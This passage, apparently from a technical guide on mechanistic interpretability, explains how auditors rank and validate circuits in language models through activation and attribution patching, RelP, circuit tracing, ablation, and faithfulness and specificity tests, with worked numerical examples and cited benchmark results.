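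The work of building such pairs is the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit searches largely confined to a few standard tasks, according to Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. An auditor without pairs can compare each activation with zero instead. Arora and colleagues tried this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and still found that circuits made of neurons were much smaller than circuits made of most other units. But this comparison also credits units that would do the same on any similar sentence, so the resulting list is less specific to the behaviour.

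### Activation patching

The most direct way to measure a unit's effect is to swap its activation between the two prompts. This is called activation patching, and it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt that shows the behaviour and record the metric.
2. Run it on the counterpart and save every unit's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one unit's activation with the saved value. Let all later parts of the model recompute.
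4. Record how far the metric falls, then repeat step 3 for the next unit.

If m is the metric, a is the unit's activation on the original prompt and a′ is its activation on the counterpart, then:

effect of the unit = m(original run) − m(original run with a replaced by a′)

The auditor averages this over many pairs. One advantage of using a′ instead of zero is that the unit takes this value on a similar prompt. The auditor can also start from the counterpart and insert the activation from the original, to test whether the unit is enough to restore some of the behaviour.

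This method can require too many runs. After the first two runs, each unit needs one extra run per pair. That is manageable for the 156 components of GPT-2 small. But a model with 2 billion parameters, such as Gemma 2 2B, has over 200,000 neurons, and testing each one separately at 20 token positions would take more than 4 million runs per pair. Testing connections takes many runs even in small models, because connections far outnumber components. Mueller and colleagues patched connections one by one only in their two smallest models.

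A second problem remains even if the auditor can patch every unit. Patching one unit at a time measures its effect while the rest of the model can compensate. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, demonstrate this on the indirect-object circuit, whose backup heads copy the name when the name movers fail. Ordinary patching gave the backup heads an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have ranked the backups higher. The order reversed when the researchers also averaged over runs in which they held various later heads at their original values to stop those heads from compensating. The name movers then had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

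### Estimating the swap from gradients

To avoid running the model once per unit, researchers estimate the effect of each swap from the gradient of the metric at the unit's activation. Multiplying this gradient by the size of the swap gives an attribution score:

one-gradient score = (a − a′) × (gradient of m at a)

If the unit's output is a vector, as a head's is, the auditor multiplies entry by entry and adds the results. One backward pass gives the gradients for all units at once, so the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many units the model has. This method is called attribution patching.

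Suppose a unit's activation is 3.0 on the prompt that shows the behaviour and 1.0 on its counterpart. If the gradient at 3.0 is 0.4, the unit's score is (3.0 − 1.0) × 0.4 = 0.8.

This would be exact if the metric changed at a constant rate. But suppose some later step in the model has nearly reached its maximum when the unit is at 3.0, so that the metric hardly responds there, although it responds strongly at lower values:

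| Activation | Gradient |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 0.40 |

If the gradient falls evenly between these values, its average is 0.75, and the metric drops by 2.0 × 0.75 = 1.5 when the auditor makes the swap. The one-gradient score is only about half of the true effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports a larger error in the indirect-object circuit, where attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 4.11, a previous-token head, by a factor of 4.4.

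Integrated gradients corrects this by using the average gradient between the two values:

integrated score = (a − a′) × (average gradient of m between a′ and a)

For the unit above, this gives 1.5, the same as the effect of the actual swap. The two match because adding up a rate of change along a path gives the total change, as long as nothing else changes. In practice, software estimates this total by sampling the gradient at a few points. Five evenly spaced points ending at 3.0 give an estimate of 1.36, and ten give 1.43.

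However, moving each unit along its own path would take even more runs than patching it, so researchers move many units together. One version shifts all the activations in a layer at once, so the number of runs grows with the number of layers. Another version needs fewer runs. It shifts the input itself, by blending the vectors that encode the tokens of the two prompts, and uses the resulting gradients throughout the model. Mueller and colleagues used five steps for each version. In both, the paths differ from those of single swaps, so the scores are again estimates, though usually better ones.

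### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the cost of a single backward pass but changes what that pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

RelP score = (a − a′) × ρ

To compute ρ, they run the ordinary backward pass with some parts of the model treated as constants:

| Step in the model | Treatment in the backward pass |
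|---|---|
| Normalisation | The scale is a constant |
| Activation function SiLU, x × σ(x) | The factor σ(x) is a constant |
| Attention | The attention weights are constants |
| Product of two signals in an MLP block | Each signal gets half of the credit |

The SiLU row shows why this can help. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2 it equals 0.88, so the output is 1.76, and reducing x to zero would remove all of it. The true gradient at x = 2 is 1.09, which gives an estimate of 2.18, whereas RelP uses the constant 0.88 and gets exactly 1.76. The last row halves each score to prevent double counting. If two signals of 3 and 4 multiply to 12, removing either one removes all 12, so without halving their scores would add up to 24.

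Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences in eight models. RelP was closer to the exact effects across the models, most clearly for MLP blocks and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients.

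Because RelP treats attention weights as constants, it misses any effect a unit has by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work this way, steering the name movers away from "John". An auditor who suspects such a mechanism should patch the heads directly.

### Scoring the connections

A ranking of units doesn't show how they work together. Gradients can score connections too. If component u feeds component v through the residual stream, then:

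score of u → v = (change in u's output between the prompts) × (gradient of m at v's input)

Edge attribution patching scores the connection between a unit u and a component v that reads its output. Unlike when scoring a whole unit, the auditor takes the gradient at the input of v, so the score covers only what u contributes through v. One forward and backward calculation scores every connection, and integrated gradients can also replace the single gradient. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes ranking units by the sum of their connections' absolute scores.

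Arora and colleagues score a connection between two neurons by how much of the target neuron's importance comes from the source neuron. If the target has an activation of 2.0 and an importance score of 1.2, and the source supplies 0.5 of the 2.0, the connection carries a quarter of the target's score, or 0.3. The researchers also block gradients that pass through the MLP blocks in between, so that each connection counts only the direct route. This gave more faithful circuits than including the indirect routes.

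Estimated scores can also narrow the set of candidates for a more careful search. Khadka's program started from the 3,000 connections in GPT-2 small with the highest integrated-gradient scores, then removed connections, using patching to check the effect. It kept some connections that had low scores but mattered in these checks.

### Circuit tracing on a single prompt

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, another way to draw connections. It explains one prediction on one prompt and needs no counterpart. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version for open-weight models that have transcoders.

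The method first builds a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the MLP blocks. It keeps the transcoders' error terms, so the output on the prompt being studied doesn't change. It then fixes the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt, which makes the input to each feature a weighted sum of the token encodings, earlier features and error terms.

That makes the direct effects exact rather than estimated. If an earlier feature is active at 0.7 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a later feature's input, their connection has a weight of 0.35. One backward pass from a feature gives the weights of all connections into it. The software starts from the most likely next tokens, by default the top ten or as many as make up 95% of the probability, and works back to the prompt. It then removes weak features and connections. A person groups the remaining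 features that seem to do similar work and labels each group.

In the standard example, a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it could first work out the state and then recall its capital. Both routes produce the same answer, so the reply alone isn't enough to tell which one the model takes. Anthropic's researchers found features for Texas on the way to the answer in their own models, and Hanna and colleagues found them in Gemma 2 2B. They then multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and turned on features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, at ten times their usual strength. This cut the probability of "Austin", originally the top answer, from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the top answer at 30%.

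This supports the two-step account, because the researchers changed only the state and the model gave the matching capital. But they had to push the features far beyond their usual range, so the result is stronger evidence that the Texas features can control the answer than of how much the model normally relies on them.

Arora and colleagues had no counterpart prompt either when they traced the same question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They used the sum of the five highest logits as their metric, compared each neuron with zero, and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum. Their groups of neurons match Anthropic's groups of features, but the people who chose and grouped the neurons already knew Anthropic's result. Some neurons also don't fit their group's label neatly. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the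 "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un".

Fixing the attention weights has the same drawback here as in RelP, and a large share of the effect may come from the error terms. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into a coherent account of a task, so an auditor studying a general tendency would have to compare graphs largely by hand.

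### Which methods rank units best?

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers had been testing each new method on different tasks with different measures. It has four main tasks and four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. For each method, they build circuits of increasing size by adding the connections it ranks highest first, starting with 0.1% of the model's connections and ending with all of them. They replace the activations outside the circuit with those from the counterpart prompt and measure faithfulness, the share of the behaviour metric that remains.

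Two metrics summarise the results. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. The two can disagree when a circuit leaves out units that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. The circuit can then outperform the full model, raising its faithfulness above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. CPR is therefore better suited to finding the units that promote a behaviour, and CMD to finding all the units that affect it.

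The table gives CMD for selected results. "Science" is the harder of two sets of school science questions. Arora and colleagues supplied the RelP figures later.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
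| Connections, one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Connections, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Connections, RelP | – | – | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Whole components, one gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Ranking connections worked far better than ranking whole components, probably because including a component brings in all its connections, needed or not. Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen, where Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples because of the computation required. They add that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

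No gradient method is best everywhere. Averaged over the five Llama tasks, RelP and the simple one-gradient score tie at 0.08, ahead of integrated gradients on inputs at 0.10. RelP has a clear advantage for neurons but not for these coarser units.

Later work has improved the scores in several ways. In a competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team averaged the scores of four methods. This raised CPR for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients on inputs. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that some connections help on certain examples and hurt on others, so they kept only those whose scores had a consistent sign across repeated samples of the data. This lowered CMD slightly in several cases, but on the multiple-choice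 task in Llama, CMD was 0.45, far worse than with the simple methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* adds a correction for the curvature that a single gradient ignores, and beats both the one-gradient and integrated scores on CPR and CMD in five of six settings.

Learning the ranking gives the largest reported gain. In *Matryoshka attribution*, every unit starts with the same score. At each training step, the program draws a random circuit size, keeps most of the highest-scoring units' original activation, and moves the rest towards their values on the counterpart. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the behaviour. Because the size varies, one training run produces a ranking that works for both small and large circuits. The paper reports first place on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

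That lead should be read with caution, because a circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits show the behaviour several times more strongly than the model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found considerable overshoot in the indirect-object task. Their own method also learns a ranking, but it swaps whole sets of units at once so that backups can't hide the main heads. It beat the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD and on two measures that Vaidyanathan's team designed. The Matryoshka attribution paper also criticises CPR for giving most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking earns about 0.25 just from circuits that contain more than half of the model.

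An auditor with limited computing power can reasonably start with gradient scores for connections and RelP for neurons, then use exact patching on the units ranked near the top. The benchmark's tasks all have short, known answers, so it offers little guidance on which method would work best for flattery. Any of these methods will return a ranking for any metric, even when no compact mechanism exists, so the auditor still has to test whether the candidates produce the behaviour.

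## What shows that the named components cause the behaviour?

To show that the top units in a ranking produce a behaviour, the auditor has to intervene on them and check that the same intervention on other units has less effect. The two basic experiments are to remove the top units and see whether the behaviour disappears, and to remove everything else and see whether it remains. The results of both depend on how the auditor removes the units.

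### Three ways to remove a component

Later parts of a model always receive some number from each unit, so ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that should carry no information about the behaviour. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on another prompt, such as the counterpart in a contrast pair. Activation patching is therefore a form of resample ablation when it overwrites a unit's activation with its value on the counterpart.

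Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.2 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4.8 when it is singular, and the auditor removes it on a plural prompt:

| Method | New value | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the neuron contributes, including a level of about 5 that later parts may rely on |
| Mean | 5.0 | The difference between plural and singular |
| Resample | 4.8 | The same difference, with evidence for a singular subject in its place |

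Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. This lets an auditor study one task without destroying general functions such as basic grammar. But both methods miss whatever all the prompts share, as a search with contrast pairs does. Zero ablation removes the shared information too, but it assumes that 0 is a neutral value, which nothing in the architecture guarantees.

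Each method can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. No ordinary prompt brings the neuron in the example close to 0. A mean can be just as unusual, because a neuron that is 3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half averages 0 but never takes that value. Resampling gives each unit a value that it does take on some prompt, but the combination may be impossible, with some units reflecting a plural subject and others a singular one. If the behaviour then fails, the cause may be general damage to the model rather than the loss of the unit's contribution.

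### Steering

Steering adds something to an activation instead of taking it away:

new activation = a + α × v

Here v is a direction and α is the dose. An auditor who suspects that a direction represents refusal can add it while the model reads a harmless request and see whether the model refuses. If it does, the direction can control refusal. But an effect at a large dose is little evidence of whether the model normally uses the direction, as with the Texas features in circuit tracing.

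In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measure how far the activation moves along v between two prompts that differ in the relevant property, then push the activation along v by that amount. As a control, they add random directions of the same length. They had first used a fixed push several times larger than the natural difference, in a small transformer that they trained. Random directions of that size also ruined the model's answers, so they could learn nothing about v from the test.

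Scaling a component's output carries the same risk. When Gao and Gao doubled the output of three attention heads that help a larger model answer, the behaviour metric rose by 0.40. When they multiplied the output by eight, the metric fell by 0.56.

### Faithfulness, completeness and a random control

Researchers turn the two removal experiments into scores between the intact model and a model with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues use these formulas, where m is the behaviour metric:

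faithfulness = (m with only the circuit kept − m with everything ablated) / (m intact − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with the circuit removed − m with everything ablated) / (m intact − m with everything ablated)

Lower completeness scores are better, despite the name. In the example below, the auditor also runs both experiments on a matched random control, a randomly chosen set with the same number and kinds of units as the circuit.

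| Run | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.0 | – |
| Everything ablated | 0.2 | – |
| Only the circuit kept | 3.5 | Faithfulness 3.3 / 3.8 = 0.87 |
| Circuit removed | 0.6 | Completeness 0.4 / 3.8 = 0.11 |
| Only the random set kept | 0.3 | Faithfulness 0.1 / 3.8 = 0.03 |
| Random set removed | 3.6 | Completeness 3.4 / 3.8 = 0.89 |

The faithfulness of 0.87 is evidence that the circuit is sufficient, meaning it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. The completeness of 0.11 is evidence that the circuit is necessary, meaning the model can't produce the behaviour without it. Neither score tests whether the circuit is minimal, that is, whether it needs every unit it contains. The whole model would score a perfect 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, even if many of its units weren't needed.

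The random control shows that these scores depend on which units were chosen. If a random set kept alone had also given 3.5, almost any set of that size would be enough to preserve the behaviour, perhaps because the ablation was too mild to disturb it or because the sets were very large. The circuit's 0.87 would then be no evidence that the search had found the right units. If removing a random set had also left only 0.6, the behaviour would collapse under any damage of that size, and the auditor couldn't claim that the circuit has a special role in it.

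One random set is not enough, because its result could be a fluke. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) used five for each test. Even if a circuit beats all five, a sixth random set would also beat them one time in six. Xu reports the gap between the circuit and the random sets in standard deviations of the random sets' results, but five values give a poor estimate of that spread. One gap came out at 36 standard deviations mainly because the five random sets happened to give almost identical results.

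Xu tested whether heads that tend to focus on the same inputs form a circuit. In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, zeroing such a group did more harm than zeroing random heads. In one test, removing five heads from the first layer raised the model's prediction error (loss) by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from the same layer. But the intact model gave the right next token on only 1% of these prompts, so the heads can hardly explain an ability to do the task.

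In a third model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, Xu also found a group far more coherent than chance would produce, but zeroing it improved the model's predictions. Some heads had a sharp attention pattern, yet removing them did no particular harm. Others mattered before their pattern had formed in training. Joint activity or a neat attention map therefore doesn't prove that a head contributes to the behaviour.

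### How far the scores depend on the test

Miller and colleagues list six choices in any test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate units, single connections or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to remove the signal from the original prompt or restore it in the counterpart
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

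A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made all the same choices. The same work tested published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and found that apparently minor changes to these choices often altered faithfulness considerably.

Some of these choices change what the test measures. Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection among the remaining heads in place, including those outside the circuit. Similarly, if the auditor runs the counterpart prompt and restores the circuit's original activations, the signal can also travel along connections outside the circuit, and their effect is counted as the circuit's. Miller and colleagues conclude that published scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits.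 An auditor who reports a faithfulness of 0.87 should therefore describe the whole procedure and shouldn't compare the score with one from a different procedure.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced scores with statistical tests of three ideal properties of a circuit, including equivalence and independence. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. For independence, the score of the model without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's score, as it would be if the rest of the model contained nothing relevant to the task.

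For minimality, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure how much the result changes when they remove one of the added connections. If removing one of the circuit's own connections matters no more than that, they count it as unnecessary. They applied the tests to two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand and to four that others had discovered in trained models:

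| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a function's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Despite these failures, Shi and colleagues found that the discovered circuits were far from random parts of the model. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections hardly affected how well they matched the model. The equivalence test counts how often a circuit does worse than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 3.9 on every prompt where the model scored 4.0 would therefore fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. A pass means only that the test found no evidence against the ideal, which is more likely when there are few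 prompts.

Since no single test is decisive, some newer software reports several together. CircuitKIT, the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, runs six checks on a circuit. Three of them bear on cause:

- It moves everything outside the circuit to its values on the counterpart prompt.
- It ablates everything outside the circuit with zeros or means.
- It compares the circuit with random sets of the same size and with the parts that have the largest weights.

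The other three checks repeat the search on new samples, change the prompts, and try the circuit on a related task. By default, the toolkit also leaves scores below 0 or above 1 unchanged. A negative faithfulness score means the isolated circuit pushes towards the wrong answer, which an auditor would miss if the software replaced the score with 0. When the checks disagree, the auditor still has to decide which one matches the claim in the report.

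These tests all examine which units matter. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, also tests claims about what each unit contributes. Suppose an auditor claims that a duplicate-token head in GPT-2 small passes on only the position of the repeated name. Replacing the head's output with its output from another sentence that has the repeated name in the same position should then preserve the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes every such swap that the explanation permits, throughout the model, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Miller and colleagues regard it as rigorous but often impractical, because it treats each path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A vague explanation can also pass easily, since it permits few swaps.

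### Testing a circuit for learning from examples

Gao and Gao report an unusually thorough series of tests, including several whose results counted against their claims. Their prompts list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and end with a sentence for the model to label. The main model is Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with 1,152 attention heads. They measure the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

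According to the researchers, about 20 "writer" heads mark each label in the prompt with the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose mark matches the new sentence and copy them. Other heads switch this reading on when labels repeat, turn the result into logits, or push against the most recent label (the researchers call this last group "brakes").

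The sufficiency test kept the named heads and the late MLP blocks and replaced the output of every other head, but only at the last position in the prompt. The table gives the metric for two pairs of labels.

| Heads kept | Replacement for the other heads | "foo" / "bar" | "quil" / "zorp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | – | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 67 named heads | Mean over ordinary text | −0.88 | −0.79 |
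| Random set of the same size | Mean over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| None | Mean over ordinary text | −0.81 | −0.82 |
| 79 named heads | Value from a similar prompt | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | Value from a similar prompt | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | Value from a similar prompt | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | Value from a similar prompt | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of the same size | Value from a similar prompt | −0.09 | 0.16 |

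In the first test, keeping only the 67 heads preserved none of the behaviour, which was no better than keeping random heads or no heads. Because the results did not differ between these sets, they are evidence neither for nor against the circuit. The test replaced about a thousand heads with their average outputs over ordinary text, which are 2.5 times further from the heads' real outputs than averages over prompts of the same kind. These replacements put the late layers into a state that had never occurred before.

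The researchers then took replacement values from similar prompts and added 12 heads that they had found by removing heads one at a time. They report that the resulting 79 heads kept about 60% of the metric. The share ranges from 49% to 77%, depending on the labels and on whether the replacement is a resampled value or a mean. Random sets of heads did about as badly as no heads. This supports the claim that the named heads cause much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Most of the remainder comes from the first 20 layers, where no single head matters much. Of the 640 heads there, 636 changed the metric by 0.02 or less when removed alone.

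The 189 heads, 16% of the total, did better than the intact model. The extra 110 came from a study of prompts with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", so the researchers had not chosen them to fit these prompts. With the runs with no heads as the baseline, the faithfulness formula gives about 2.3 for both pairs of labels. This supports the claim that the 189 heads are sufficient for the final step, but not that they reproduce the model, because many of the excluded heads work against the right answer. An auditor who used this circuit to predict the model's error rate would underestimate it.

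These results concern only the last position. The earlier positions ran normally, so the labels already had their marks when the test began. Gao and Gao rely on patching for evidence of the marking itself. Replacing one example's sentence with one of the other class lowered the metric by 2.87. Patching only the keys at the labels, in nine of the upper layers, reproduced 2.35 of this drop. A different sentence of the same class changed the metric by only 0.08.

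They found two mistakes that other auditors could easily make. One was in an early version of the sufficiency test, where the "similar prompt" was the same prompt with the other pair of labels. The supposedly neutral activations therefore contained information about the right answer, and the 79 heads appeared to outperform the intact model by 0.49 on "foo" and "bar". With a proper reference, they did worse than the intact model by 0.28.

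The second problem was that one experiment's result was guaranteed. Patching the keys and values at the label positions in every layer exactly reproduced the effect of swapping the two labels throughout the prompt. A reviewer pointed out that this must happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because only the label tokens differ between the two prompts, and those tokens can affect other positions only through their keys and values. The match is therefore evidence that the patching code works, but not evidence about the model.

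Removing heads in groups had a large effect on the behaviour, but no single reader was necessary in the base model. Removing 20 readers together on fresh prompts lowered the metric by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39, against 0.22 for random heads. The most important single reader accounted for only 0.09. In the chat version of the model, removing the 189 heads did as much harm as removing every head, to within 0.01, so that group is necessary there.

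Gao and Gao accept that their circuit isn't minimal in the usual sense. They explain that no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the metric, so a metric of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. This limit only partly explains the large number of readers. When the researchers removed 17 of the 20 readers and quadrupled the strength of the other three, they recovered only about half of the loss on "quil" and "zorp", and less on the other pair, so the 17 must supply something that the three lack.

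To test the mechanism further, they used prompts with 12 examples to fit a formula for how much attention each head gives to matching labels. The formula predicted attention fairly well on prompts with only one example per class, with a median error of 0.07. On prompts with 18 examples, the median error was 0.15, above the limit of 0.07 they had set in advance. So an auditor couldn't rely on the formula for prompts longer than those used to fit it.

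### Backup components

Ablation can understate a component's importance when other components compensate for its loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When the three name movers were ablated, the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

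Consider a main head P and a backup B in a model whose metric is 4.0. Removing P leaves 3.7, because B compensates. Removing B leaves 4.0, because P is still working. Removing both leaves 1.0. Tests on one head at a time would give P an effect of 0.3 and B an effect of 0, although the behaviour depends heavily on having at least one of them. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much a head's effect grows once the main heads are gone:

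growth = effect of removing B after P is gone − effect of removing B while P is present

In the example, B's growth is 2.7 − 0 = 2.7. An irrelevant head has a growth of 0, even though removing it from the intact model has the same effect as removing B. In practice, the researchers measure the effect on the model's whole output distribution rather than on one metric, so the method doesn't require a known right answer.

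On the indirect-object task, this measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best attribution score from the intact model did so 67% of the time. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers also picked 16 whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. When they used these sets in place of the name movers, the measure's 94% fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

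They then checked that the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers. After removing the name movers, they held the eight known backups at their original outputs so that these heads couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads with the highest growth lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random results varied widely.

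The method works only if the auditor already knows the main heads, and the evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with more growth tended to compensate more, but the agreement averaged only 0.12. Still, in any audit, a small effect from a single ablation doesn't show that a component plays no part in the behaviour. An auditor who disables a behaviour by removing components should also test whether the remaining components can restore it.

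The in-context learning study contains a similar case with no known backups. Removing the unnamed heads of two neighbouring layers together lowered the metric by 0.36 on "quil" and "zorp", although their separate effects added up to a drop of only 0.01. Removing some of these heads alone had raised the metric, but removing them no longer raised it once the others were gone.

### Interventions that open an unused path

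An intervention can also make a unit look more important than it is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can arise when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. To patch a direction v of length 1 from prompt A into prompt B, they replace only the part of B's activation that lies along v:

new activation = b + v × (v · a − v · b)

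Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later part of the model reads it. The second would change the answer if it moved, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Neither coordinate explains why the model answers A and B differently. Now let v = (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two:

| Copied from A into B | New activation | Effect on the answer |
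|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | None |
| Part along v | (0, 1) | The answer changes |

The patch along v uses the difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which opens a path that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. An auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that the model stores the relevant fact along v. The risk is greatest when the auditor searches for the direction whose patch has the largest effect, because that search will favour directions that mix the two coordinates in this way. The same thing can happen with subspaces of several dimensions, as the paper demonstrates on the indirect-object task.

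Critics of the paper have objected that sound explanations can fit the same description. Suppose both coordinates are 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and later parts still read only the second coordinate. Patching along v now gives (1, 1), which is the activation on A, and changes the answer by the model's usual route. Since v still contains a part that nothing reads, finding such a part doesn't prove that a result is an illusion. The auditor has to check whether the coordinates that later parts read take the patched values on ordinary prompts. Patching the whole activation is a useful second check, because it has no effect in the first case but changes the answer in the second.

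## Is the explanation specific, stable and unique?

A circuit can pass ablation tests and still mislead an auditor. Suppose removing 20 components from a chat model stops it from refusing harmful requests, while removing 20 random components has little effect. The first 20 may also be needed for arithmetic and spelling, in which case they are not specific to refusal. They may matter on the auditor's prompts but not on other prompts. Or a different set of components may pass the same tests.

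### Measuring consistency and specificity

Consistency is the extent to which the same units recur across inputs that show the behaviour. Specificity is the extent to which ablating a circuit harms its own behaviour more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both on six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
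- the indirect-object task
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
- an easy set of school science questions
- a harder set of school science questions

They used five open-weight models: the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. They scored units with RelP and with integrated gradients on the inputs, usually called EAP-IG. With each method, they built one set of circuits from components and another from MLP neurons. They used 1,000 examples per task to build the circuits and 200 others to measure accuracy.

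For each example, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. Reuse is then the share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

reuse = average over examples of (units in both the example's circuit and the task circuit) / (units in the example's circuit)

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. Only A and B appear in at least half of them, so the task circuit is {A, B}. It covers two-thirds of each of the first two circuits and one-third of the last, so reuse, the average of the three, is 56%.

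To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and recorded the accuracy lost on every task:

specificity gap = accuracy a task loses without its own circuit − average accuracy it loses without another task's circuit

If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 points without the circuits of the other five tasks, the gap is 2 points. The table gives averages over models and tasks, except where it gives a median. The last row is the accuracy lost beyond the loss from a matched random control, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

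| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Loss beyond random control | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Component circuits are consistent but not specific. Under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits are specific, but recurring neurons are only a small part of what the search finds on any one example. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 75% of examples instead of half, reuse fell below 2%. These results come from zero ablation, and mean ablation gave the same pattern. With mean ablation, the EAP-IG gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another's was 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

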